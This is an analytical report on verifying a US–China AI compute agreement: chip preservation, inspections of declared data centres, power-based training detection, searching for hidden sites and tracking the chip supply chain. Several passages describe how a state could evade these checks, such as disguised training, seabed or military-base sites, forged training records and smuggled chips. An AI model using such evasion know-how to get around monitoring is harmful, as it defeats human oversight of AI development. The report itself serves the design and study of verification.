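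Another critic complains that the plan explains how to monitor the chips and keep them under threat, but not how the two governments would make decisions (*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*). This gap matters more for a slowdown than for a halt. Under MIRI's draft, the ban stays in force if American and Chinese officials disagree. In the slowdown, they would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the limit while companies in both countries pressed them to go faster.

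The plan may also start too late. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published a forecast entitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If the forecast is right, the scenario's deal would come two years after the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. The same day the group recommended a much milder measure, verified disclosure of how companies divide up their compute, as "a promising first step".

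### Keeping the chips or destroying them

MIRI chose to preserve AI chips so that people could keep the benefits of existing models. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, and estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild if members also closed the chip factories. They decided the extra breakout time did not clearly justify destroying the chips, because they think inspectors can track them and verify their use.

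Whether that choice is sound depends on what happens if a government seizes the chips. The table compares the largest cluster allowed outside monitored sites, one seized data centre, and China's and America's total estimated compute at the start of 2026.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 290 days |
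| 1.5 million (China) | 28 minutes | 19 days |
| 10.8 million (United States) | 4 minutes | 3 days |

With 100,000 chips, a government could exceed the computation limit in MIRI's draft agreement on the day it expelled the inspectors. The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, by which time the site could have performed 17 times the permitted computation. This may not be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, partly to leave such a margin. If a dangerous model needs 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP or more, other countries would have most of a year to cut off the site's supplies, sabotage it or, as a last resort, bomb it.

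The choice looks much worse for China and the United States. Their chips are spread over many sites and companies, and no one could use them all in a single run, so the times in the last two rows are lower limits. But even a tenth of America's chips could reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in less than four weeks, compared with about six months for a tenth of China's. Either government could also do some of the preliminary experiments secretly beforehand. Other countries would therefore have the least time to stop a violation when the violator was a nuclear-armed superpower.

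Keeping chips does have one advantage in that case. If China broke the agreement, the United States could restart its own machines and would probably catch up, since it would have several times as much compute as China. China would know this beforehand, but the threat would deter it only if it wanted to win a race. Carrying out the threat would also restart the race that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

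Destruction would also make hidden chips more valuable. If every country scrapped its declared hardware and one had secretly kept 20,000 H100s, that country could complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about four years. The others might need a decade to rebuild. Governments would therefore need to be surer of finding hidden sites if they were going to destroy their chips than if they were only going to put them under guard.

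Destroying chips also achieves little while the factories keep running. World compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the industry would have added about 9 million H100-equivalents in the year before the total reached 15 million, or 25,000 a day, so it could replace a destroyed site of 100,000 chips with four days' output. Unlike the United States, China couldn't order from most of those factories.

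A better compromise might be to keep the chips but make them hard to use together. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so MIRI's draft allows officials to require slow network cables. A government that seized such a site would have to rewire it before using it for training. Members could also copy *A Narrow Path* and limit each site to 10,000 chips. A site that size would need about eight years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. But inspectors would then have more sites to watch, and MIRI prefers fewer, larger ones because they are easier to guard and disable.

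AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the Council could also lengthen breakout times by letting members replace only some of them. The draft already lets it limit annual production, a power Scher and colleagues intend mainly to prevent stockpiling. Stricter limits would give governments several years to find out whether their inspections worked before they lost most of their chips.

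## Checking what declared data centres are doing

Guarding AI chips protects other countries only if the guards can tell what the chips are doing. At a declared data centre, inspectors must confirm that nobody is training a forbidden model. They must do this without learning the weights of the owner's models, its customers' data or, at a government site, military secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a method reasonable for road traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets.

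The main approach goes back to a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that inspectors check fingerprints of a model and rerun small parts of its training, without seeing the model itself. Later plans, including MIRI's draft agreement, add cameras, meters and permanent inspectors.

### One inspection, step by step

Suppose inspectors arrive at a site that has 100,000 H100s. The owner says the site runs existing models for customers and does a little permitted training.

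Inspectors first count the chips and check their serial numbers against the register the country has submitted. This check also shows whether the owner has secretly sold any. From the count, inspectors can calculate the most computation the site could do.

Next they seal the equipment and install tamper-proof cameras, so that nobody can remove or rewire chips between visits. This part needs no new technology. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already runs more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites and has over 23,000 seals in place.

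Power meters and devices on the network cables show how hard the chips are working and how much data they exchange. These readings can show that a site is busier than its owner admits, but not which AI model the chips are working on.

Shavit's scheme checks what declared data centres are doing by taking snapshots. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses the chip and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, and the inspectors get only a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the hash, but a different model would produce a different hash, so the owner can't substitute another one later.

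In the last step, inspectors rerun part of the training. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data in the order it was used, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors pick a few stretches between saved copies and repeat the training on a separate cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. If the rerun starts from one saved copy and ends very close to the next, the record is probably genuine. The match is never perfect because small hardware effects make even identical runs drift apart. The inspectors learn whether the record is consistent and whether the training was within the rules, while the data and weights stay inside the cluster.

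Rerunning everything would take as much computing power as the original work, so the method depends on small samples. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% far more readily than one of 20%. Forgery is the bigger difficulty. Researchers had already defeated earlier versions of this test, and Shavit left the design of a reliable version as an open problem. Developers could make forgery harder by submitting hashes of their data and settings before training starts, and inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which seven include sending inspectors to data centres but only three include rerunning declared work.

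With these records, the owner can show that the chips had no time left for a forbidden run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. A run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft, needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total, so the owner would have to account for more than 99% of the site's time. With a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the records could be much less complete, because a forbidden run would occupy the whole site for over nine months.

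### How many chips to check

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. A large training run uses many chips, and a single snapshot that matches no declared work is enough to expose it. If the inspectors choose chips at random:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips holding evidence)<sup>number of chips checked</sup>

Suppose a country has declared a million H100s and secretly uses 10,000 of them for a month. Shavit suggests that each chip save a snapshot every ten days on average. At that rate, 95% of the 10,000 chips would save at least one snapshot in 30 days, so 0.95% of all the country's chips would hold evidence of the secret run. The table also includes a secret run that uses only 1,000 chips.

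| Chips checked that month | Chance of catching a run on 10,000 chips | Chance of catching a run on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 5% |
| 100 | 62% | 9% |
| 250 | 91% | 21% |
| 500 | 99% | 38% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 61% |
| 2,500 | Over 99.9% | 91% |

If a violator uses a tenth as many chips for a training run, inspectors need ten times as many checks to catch it. But the run also takes ten times as long, and inspectors return every month, so they have more chances to detect it. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer improves a violator's chance of escaping by less than 5%.

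The amount of work depends mainly on the world's computing power and the smallest run inspectors want to catch. Shavit's full formula implies that a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP anywhere among 15 million H100-equivalents would take about 1.15 million checks a year. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take only 1,150. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if owners send them to a central site. MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would therefore need around 1,150 inspectors, about four times the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, while a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need one or two.

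These figures are somewhat optimistic. A snapshot from early in a run doesn't show that the run later passed the limit, so the formula guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors would have to do twice as many checks to catch a run at the limit. The work would also grow with the world's stock of chips.

Random checks are also slow. They are meant to find a violation within a month of its end, but 100,000 H100s can exceed MIRI's limit in seven hours. The prospect of getting caught may deter a government, but to stop a run in progress, inspectors need instruments that monitor the chips continuously.

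### Telling training from running a model

When a model answers a question, the chips pass data forward through it once for each piece of the answer. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the errors, then update the weights. These extra steps change the pattern of the chips' power use.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether an outsider could tell what kind of work a chip was doing. They clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the moment when the chip updates the model's weights.

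They then disguised the training in four ways. The software still detected at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48% to 88% in the fourth when it had not seen the disguise before. An extra rule raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a violator would need more chips or more time.

A violator could always invent a disguise that nobody has tested. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore trained a monitor only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. In a test on one H200 in November, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

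That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them by looking for groups of chips that set off alarms together, since a large run needs many chips at once. Even a real alarm would show only that a chip was doing something undeclared. The monitor reacted the same way to non-AI work as to training, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

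The monitor also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. Recordings from a single day were too narrow, because 29% of the same work looked unfamiliar on other days. If a recording left out a permitted task, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. Corrupted recordings were more dangerous, because the monitor could then fail to flag training. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the monitor with training they had arranged themselves.

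Nobody yet knows how well this works on a cluster of thousands of chips serving many different models. Kimpson used one small model, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), which considers a whole site's electricity use, relies on simulated data.

It is harder to tell how much computation a site has done in total. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone set only a weak limit on hidden work. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. Under the most favourable conditions, which included rerunning the declared work, the possible hidden work fell to 5.9% of capacity. The measurements were made on older A100 chips, but if the same share applied to 100,000 H100s, a site could hide a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in two days. A run of 10<sup>27</sup>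 FLOP would take more than five years. Power meters are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit on the size of a run than a low one.

The slow network cables that MIRI's draft allows would make large-scale training physically difficult, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would then have to check only the cables, not any code. One such group of H100s would need about 620 years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, but only seven and a half months to reach MIRI's limit. Enforcing that limit would require smaller groups or additional checks, or both if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

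The boundary between training and inference is also becoming less clear. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt tasks and then training them on the results, and the attempts are inference. A site could do much of the work of improving a model while appearing to serve customers.

Inference itself can be dangerous, for example if people use an existing model to do the research for a better one. Scher and colleagues considered this a minor problem because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough. Models have improved a lot since then. To control how people use them, inspectors would need to know something about the questions and answers, which is the information customers and governments most want to keep private.

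### Whom the two sides must trust

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation without the others. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, on the network cables or the power supply. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

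Features inside the chip could give the most detailed picture, but they require the most trust. Beijing and Washington would both have to believe that the designer and the factory had left no secret way to switch the features off, whether the chip was an American design or Huawei's. Shavit adds that an owner with unlimited physical access can eventually defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would still have to examine chips for damage.

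Some of these features already exist. The H100 has a secure mode that shields a program even from the machine's owner and can prove to an outsider which program is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey, reports that the secure mode did not yet work across several chips at once, so it could not verify a large training run. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that features able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years. They think engineers could fit them to existing chips in one to two more years if inspectors were already tracking the chips.

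Cryptographic proofs could replace some of this trust. A developer can prove mathematically that a computation ran as described, and anyone can check the proof without relying on the hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies the computing this requires as the main obstacle. Rerunning parts of the work takes much less, but it can only show that the computation probably ran as described.

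Devices outside the chips work even if the chip makers can't be trusted, and they can be installed in existing data centres. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that readings from the chip's own sensors pass through software that the owner controls, so the owner could falsify them. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem, but the owner then has to worry about what else it records, and the inspector has to worry about tampering, which probably means keeping someone on site.

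*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would address both concerns. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world, hashes all the data that passes through them and sends the inspector only the hashes. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can see what the other's equipment sends without being able to change it. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the original data to a secure facility, which checks that the data match the declared work. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 such checks would have a 96% chance of revealing it.

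Nobody has built the complete device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. Even with the device in place, in the worst case they considered, the operator of a very large data centre could smuggle out a trained model in under three days. The device also can't detect a forbidden model that stays in the building, because it monitors only the outside connections. Cankaya and colleagues are working on similar devices for the cables between chips.

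Trust is also a problem for the cluster that reruns work, because it handles both sides' most valuable secrets. Its chips come from the same few suppliers as all the others. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which found that no single technique can show that a chip is free of hidden flaws planted by a highly capable government. Two governments could more easily agree to guard a small cluster together than to trust every chip in each other's data centres, but Baker and colleagues still list building such a cluster as an unsolved task.

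Human inspectors are the most readily available option. The United States already keeps two government inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for immature technology, since a person can count chips and follow cables without special hardware. But the owner has to trust foreign inspectors not to steal secrets, which is difficult for a company whose trained models fit on a few disks.

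MIRI's draft would use more automatic monitoring at military and intelligence sites and give foreigners less access to them. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to put its project in one of those sites. Checks would also be weakest there, because automatic methods are the least developed.

Employees can report violations that instruments miss. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and a large secret project would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that how well these methods work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. An engineer who reports a violation by her own government takes a far greater risk than one who reports an employer, particularly in China.

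The six layers are also meant for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. MIRI's limit is much stricter, since a project with 80 H100s could exceed it in a year. Even for the large projects, Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is more hopeful about the long run and outlines methods that could work even under pessimistic assumptions. But Harack wants governments to pay for the research now, because it could lower the cost of inspections and the risk to secrets.

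### Why shutdown is the fallback

When inspections leave doubt, MIRI's draft calls for switching the chips off, which is much easier to check than how they are used. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a site with 100,000 draws about 100 megawatts, and 1,000 chips doing forbidden work would account for only 1% of the reading. If the site were supposed to be off, the roughly one megawatt drawn by those chips would stand out immediately. This check would also reveal nothing about the owner's models or customers.

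Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown reliable even if every other method fails, because a monitored site's operator can cut the power to all its chips from one place. Inspectors would still have to stay, or leave seals and meters behind, to make sure nobody turned the power back on.

Shutting down a data centre stops all the work its chips were doing for customers. If an agreement began today, inspectors could probably approve sites with simple, stable work and slow connections between chips. Large sites with many customers and constantly changing work would be much harder to approve, and their owners would lose the most from a shutdown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better monitoring to make governments more willing to sign, because more of their data centres could stay open.

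## Finding data centres that were not declared

Inspectors who check every chip on a country's register still cannot detect a training run on chips that aren't on it. Random checks would almost certainly expose a month-long secret run on 10,000 declared chips, but not if those chips were in an unreported warehouse. Strict monitoring of declared sites also gives a government that intends to cheat a good reason to use undeclared ones. The rest of an agreement is therefore worth little unless other countries can find undeclared data centres.

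In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten try to find where enforcement would fail first. They start from the principle that any hardware that could be used to break an agreement must be under control, and divide the task into three problems. Members must stop monitored chips from being used for forbidden work, ensure that all new chips go to monitored sites, and find any existing chips that have been withheld.

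They sorted the policies in eight proposals by the sub-problem each one addresses, then asked whether the best available solution would still work as the forbidden facility got smaller. Control of monitored chips still works, because inspectors can cut the power to a site of any size. Control of new chips also works for now, because so few companies make them. The search for hidden chips is the first to fail as facilities shrink, and the proposals neglect it. Aguirre's plan and the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues include no method for it.

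These results are about what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial obstacles, and they don't examine how the United States and China would each check that the other was honestly policing its own territory.

### What a site looks like from outside

Cooling equipment is the feature that best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, but the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Smaller data centres can use the same cooling equipment as neighbouring buildings, which makes them harder to identify this way. The table combines the paper's findings on unconcealed sites with the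 time each would need for a forbidden run.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite image shows | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A large, obvious data centre | 7 hours | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers too big for the building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hotel or supermarket | 29 days | 80 years |
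| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days | 800 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That would be enough to enforce a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, since any site able to break it within a year or two would be larger. It falls far short of what MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would require, because a single container of chips could reach that limit in less than a year.

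The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes mainly from a program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The program identified every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. A program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so these four misses don't establish the size below which detection fails. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that their figure rests on this one analysis and that a greater effort might find smaller sites.

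Recognising a known data centre is also easier than searching a country for unknown ones. If a program wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000, a search of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false leads. By one estimate, the world has only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, though that is probably an undercount.

### Hiding a large site

A government could hide a data centre underground, or inside a factory that already used a lot of power and cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites, aircraft and electricity records to fail against deliberate concealment of a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and to work only partly against one with 100,000. They think the larger site would be difficult to hide, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of any size between the two. They add that nobody has studied concealment in much depth.

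One of the few detailed studies, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), considers a seabed data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 megawatts including servers and switches. Seawater would cool it easily, and ordinary submarine cables could power it. At about 35 metres, a depth a Chinese company already uses, the heat would probably not show at the surface.

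Repairs are the main difficulty with hiding a data centre on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the work was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour, and many of the common faults need a person to unplug a part or clean a fibre. Because technicians couldn't reach a sealed capsule on the seabed, it would need enormous numbers of spare chips and connections. Building it would also be hard to hide, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables and most broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues therefore think a cheat would be more likely to build underground or disguise a site on land. Repairs are a weakness there too, since a large hidden site needs technicians and spare parts for as long as it runs.

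A state could also spread the work over many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that better methods of distributed training could let clusters of around 5,000 chips carry out a large run together. Twenty of these would equal one site of 100,000 chips, and each would draw about 5 megawatts, less than anything Clymer's program reliably found. But if each site had an independent 5% chance of discovery, searchers would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. The sites would also have to exchange data constantly, which would give investigators links to follow. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such an operation secret.

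The safest place to hide an undeclared data centre may be inside a declared one, where nobody would question the electricity use or the cooling towers. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Counting the missing chips

Investigators can also trace the chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to looking for secret buildings because the supply chain is narrow and a chip remains useful evidence wherever its owner puts it. If factories and sellers know how many chips they delivered, investigators can subtract the registered chips and ask where the rest went.

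Koopmanschap and Barten tried a version of this with Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to a named company. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.4 million had other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

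The numbers are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI counts one of Google's recent chips, for example, as 2.3, so a million missing H100-equivalents could be far fewer physical chips. The million is also a judgement about how well further tracing would go. It seems reasonable, because many of the "other" owners can be identified, including smaller cloud companies, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own hardware. The cloud company CoreWeave alone has 850 megawatts of data centres, enough for roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents at a little over a kilowatt each.

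A more serious weakness of the bound is that a chip's owner can be known when its location is not. The Epoch AI project that maps individual data centres had then located only 15% of the 20.2 million. If Beijing ordered Alibaba to hand over 200,000 chips, all of them would have a known owner, so none would count towards the missing million. Inspectors could still use sales records to notice that Alibaba had declared fewer chips than it had bought, but the records wouldn't show where the missing chips were.

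In a case in Malaysia, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China.

Smuggled chips weaken the bound further. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. These chips are missing from Epoch AI's figure for China and presumably appear in the accounts of whoever first bought them. The middle estimate is two thirds of the supposed million, and the top of the range exceeds it. Most of the smuggled chips probably do ordinary commercial work, and Beijing could declare them. But if it did not, other countries would have no reliable sales record with which to contradict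 it. Together, 660,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about six weeks.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 and projected similar growth in 2026. If investigators still couldn't account for 5% of the stock, the number of untraced chips would rise from one million to three million by the end of 2026. These figures count chips sold, though, and probably only about 12 to 16 million of the 20 million were running at the end of 2025, so some of the untraced chips may not have been installed yet.

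The AI Futures Project has tried to estimate how much compute China could hide if it began a year before a deal. A reader's comment under *Plan A*, the project's July 2026 list of questions for further research, quotes its answer of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, or 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents. Astral Codex Ten presents the result as confidence that at least 98.5% of China's chips would be under inspection. That is a much stronger claim, because China has only about 1.8 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's estimates, including smuggled ones, so 1.4% of the world's compute would be about 16% of China's. The project says its staff had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

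### Records, witnesses and spies

Some methods of finding a site work from abroad, and others need help from the government under suspicion.

| Method | Whose consent it needs | How a government could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nobody's | Build underground or inside a factory |
| Aircraft and drones | The host's, for its airspace | Refuse flights |
| Electricity records | The host's power companies | Generate power on site |
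| Sales and shipping records | The supplier countries' | Use front companies, or stockpile early |
| Reports by whistleblowers | Nobody's | Employ few people and watch them closely |
| Interviews with staff | The host's | Coach them or keep them away |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Nobody's | Isolate the site and its network |
| Ground sensors | Usually the host's, for access nearby | Dampen the vibration |
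| Visits to suspected sites | The host's, and under MIRI's draft the Council's | Refuse, delay or veto |

Data centres use a lot of electricity at a nearly constant rate, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. Power companies could search their records for that pattern. Scher and colleagues add that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines leading to large users. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States had 137 known cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. An unexplained load of 10 megawatts is therefore a lead that investigators must check in some other way, and a site with its own generators may leave no record.

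Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal what a building is for, which photographs of its roof can't. The chance that someone talks rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each member of staff had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of 50 would have a 39% chance of exposure that year and a team of 300 a 95% chance. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, which real colleagues don't, and a government would choose staff it trusted. Investigators can also watch for well-known researchers who suddenly leave their jobs and stop publishing, a method included in two of the eight proposals. Small projects are harder to detect by any of these methods, just as small buildings are harder to spot by satellite.

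Electronic spying is of limited use because the traffic between chips during training stays on the site's internal network, which a careful operator can disconnect from the outside world. Sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and fans could reveal an underground site, but only if someone had already placed them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion.

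### Why five methods may be no better than one

Several weak search methods can be strong in combination if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a country hides a site with 50,000 chips and other governments search for it in five ways. The first column shows an invented chance that each method finds the site in one year. The second shows the combined chance if the methods are independent.

| Methods in use | All independent | Even chance that one act of secrecy defeats them all |
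|---|---|---|
| Satellite images (30%) | 30% | 15% |
| Plus electricity records (20%) | 44% | 22% |
| Plus sales records (40%) | 66% | 33% |
| Plus whistleblowers and interviews (30%) | 76% | 38% |
| Plus spies (40%) | 86% | 43% |
| All five for a second year | 98% | 49% |

The last column allows for a government that puts the site under an existing military base. The base's generators hide the electricity use, and its other buildings explain the cooling equipment. The staff are soldiers whom the government already watches, and it can turn inspectors away on grounds of national security. If it bought the chips through front companies before the agreement, the sales records won't help either. The calculation becomes:

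chance of detection = chance that the secrecy fails × (1 − chance that every method misses)

If there is an even chance that the secrecy holds, the chance of finding the site cannot exceed 50%, however many methods the searchers add or years they look. Koopmanschap and Barten treat visual and electrical evidence as independent, so a site that escapes one may still show up in the other. That is true of a site in an ordinary building on the public grid, but not of one under a base with its own power.

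Searchers can raise their maximum chance of finding a hidden data centre by using evidence that the violator doesn't control. A violator can hide a building on a base in western China, but it can't erase delivery records in Taiwan or California. If checking sales records still had a 40% chance of success when every other method failed, the overall chance of detection in the first year would rise from 43% to 63%. An informer inside the ministry that pays for the base would have a similar effect. A sixth method that depended on seeing the site would add almost nothing.

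### What intelligence agencies could add

All the figures for detection by size come from open research, and intelligence agencies can do more. They have sharper satellites, agents abroad, intercepted communications and long experience of looking for secret weapons programmes. They can also interfere with supplies. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) describes a Reuters report that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in servers they thought likely to end up in China. A tracker can lead investigators to a building that satellite analysts would have missed. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that agencies may have abilities that don't appear in public work, so the true detection limit could well be below 10,000 chips.

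Outsiders can't tell how often intelligence agencies find hidden data centres, because the agencies don't publish their success rates and a government that wanted a treaty might overstate them. Some evidence suggests that officials can miss a big project. When Bloomberg reported on Chinese companies' plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in Xinjiang, none of its sources familiar with American investigations said they had known about the construction, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Those sources also doubted that smugglers could gather so many chips in one place, and Nvidia replied that announcing a data centre is very different from building one. Bloomberg's sources may not have known what the spy agencies knew, but the companies hadn't tried very hard to hide the plan, since they had described it in public.

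AI may help both the states looking for undeclared data centres and the states hiding them. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an essay on the CIA's website, predicts that AI will make technical spying cheap while flooding the world with false information and perhaps making electronic communications less secure. It concludes that human sources will matter more. But it notes that they could also become harder to run, because a country's security services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents.

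Finding a site is only useful if the finder can convince others. An agency that learned of a hidden cluster from one informer might keep quiet to protect that person. If it made only a vague charge, the accused government could dismiss it as a pretext. The AI Futures Project's range for China describes what Beijing could hide without giving Washington "unambiguous evidence", so Washington might suspect much more than it could prove. An agreement that let foreign inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice would turn a secret tip into evidence that anyone could examine, but MIRI's draft lets the accused superpower veto the visit.

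The passage of time may help the searchers if members also control the supply of new chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, hidden stocks would then matter mainly when a country joins, because the country could not replenish them later. The hidden chips would be little use after a few years. Until then, better training methods would let them do more each year, so the first few years would be the most dangerous.

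## Cutting off the supply of new chips

A hidden stock of AI chips shrinks only if its owner can't add to it, so members of an agreement would have to track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. This is the most promising part of enforcement because few companies can make the chips. The United States has already tried part of this, seeking since October 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China without China's cooperation.

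### From design to data centre

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips but don't manufacture them. Their engineers use specialised software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and send the finished design to a factory, usually one of TSMC's.

TSMC builds up the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers. For the finest layers, it uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines from ASML, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light of a very short wavelength.

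The processor still needs high-bandwidth memory. In a stage called packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and several stacks of memory side by side on a common base. Koopmanschap and Barten found no other company that could do this at a comparable scale or with as few defects. Firms such as Supermicro and Dell then build the packaged chips into servers, which cloud companies and other buyers install.

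| Stage | Main firms | What inspectors could register | How members could stop supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei and Cambricon in China | The design and the customer | Withhold design software |
| Lithography | ASML | Each machine and its location | Refuse to sell or repair machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Wafers started and working chips produced | Halt the production line |
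| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks delivered to each customer | Stop deliveries |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips, by serial number | Hold the chips |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell and others | Which chips are in which server | Refuse to ship |
| Data centre | Cloud companies, governments and others | Arrival and installation | Refuse permission to install |

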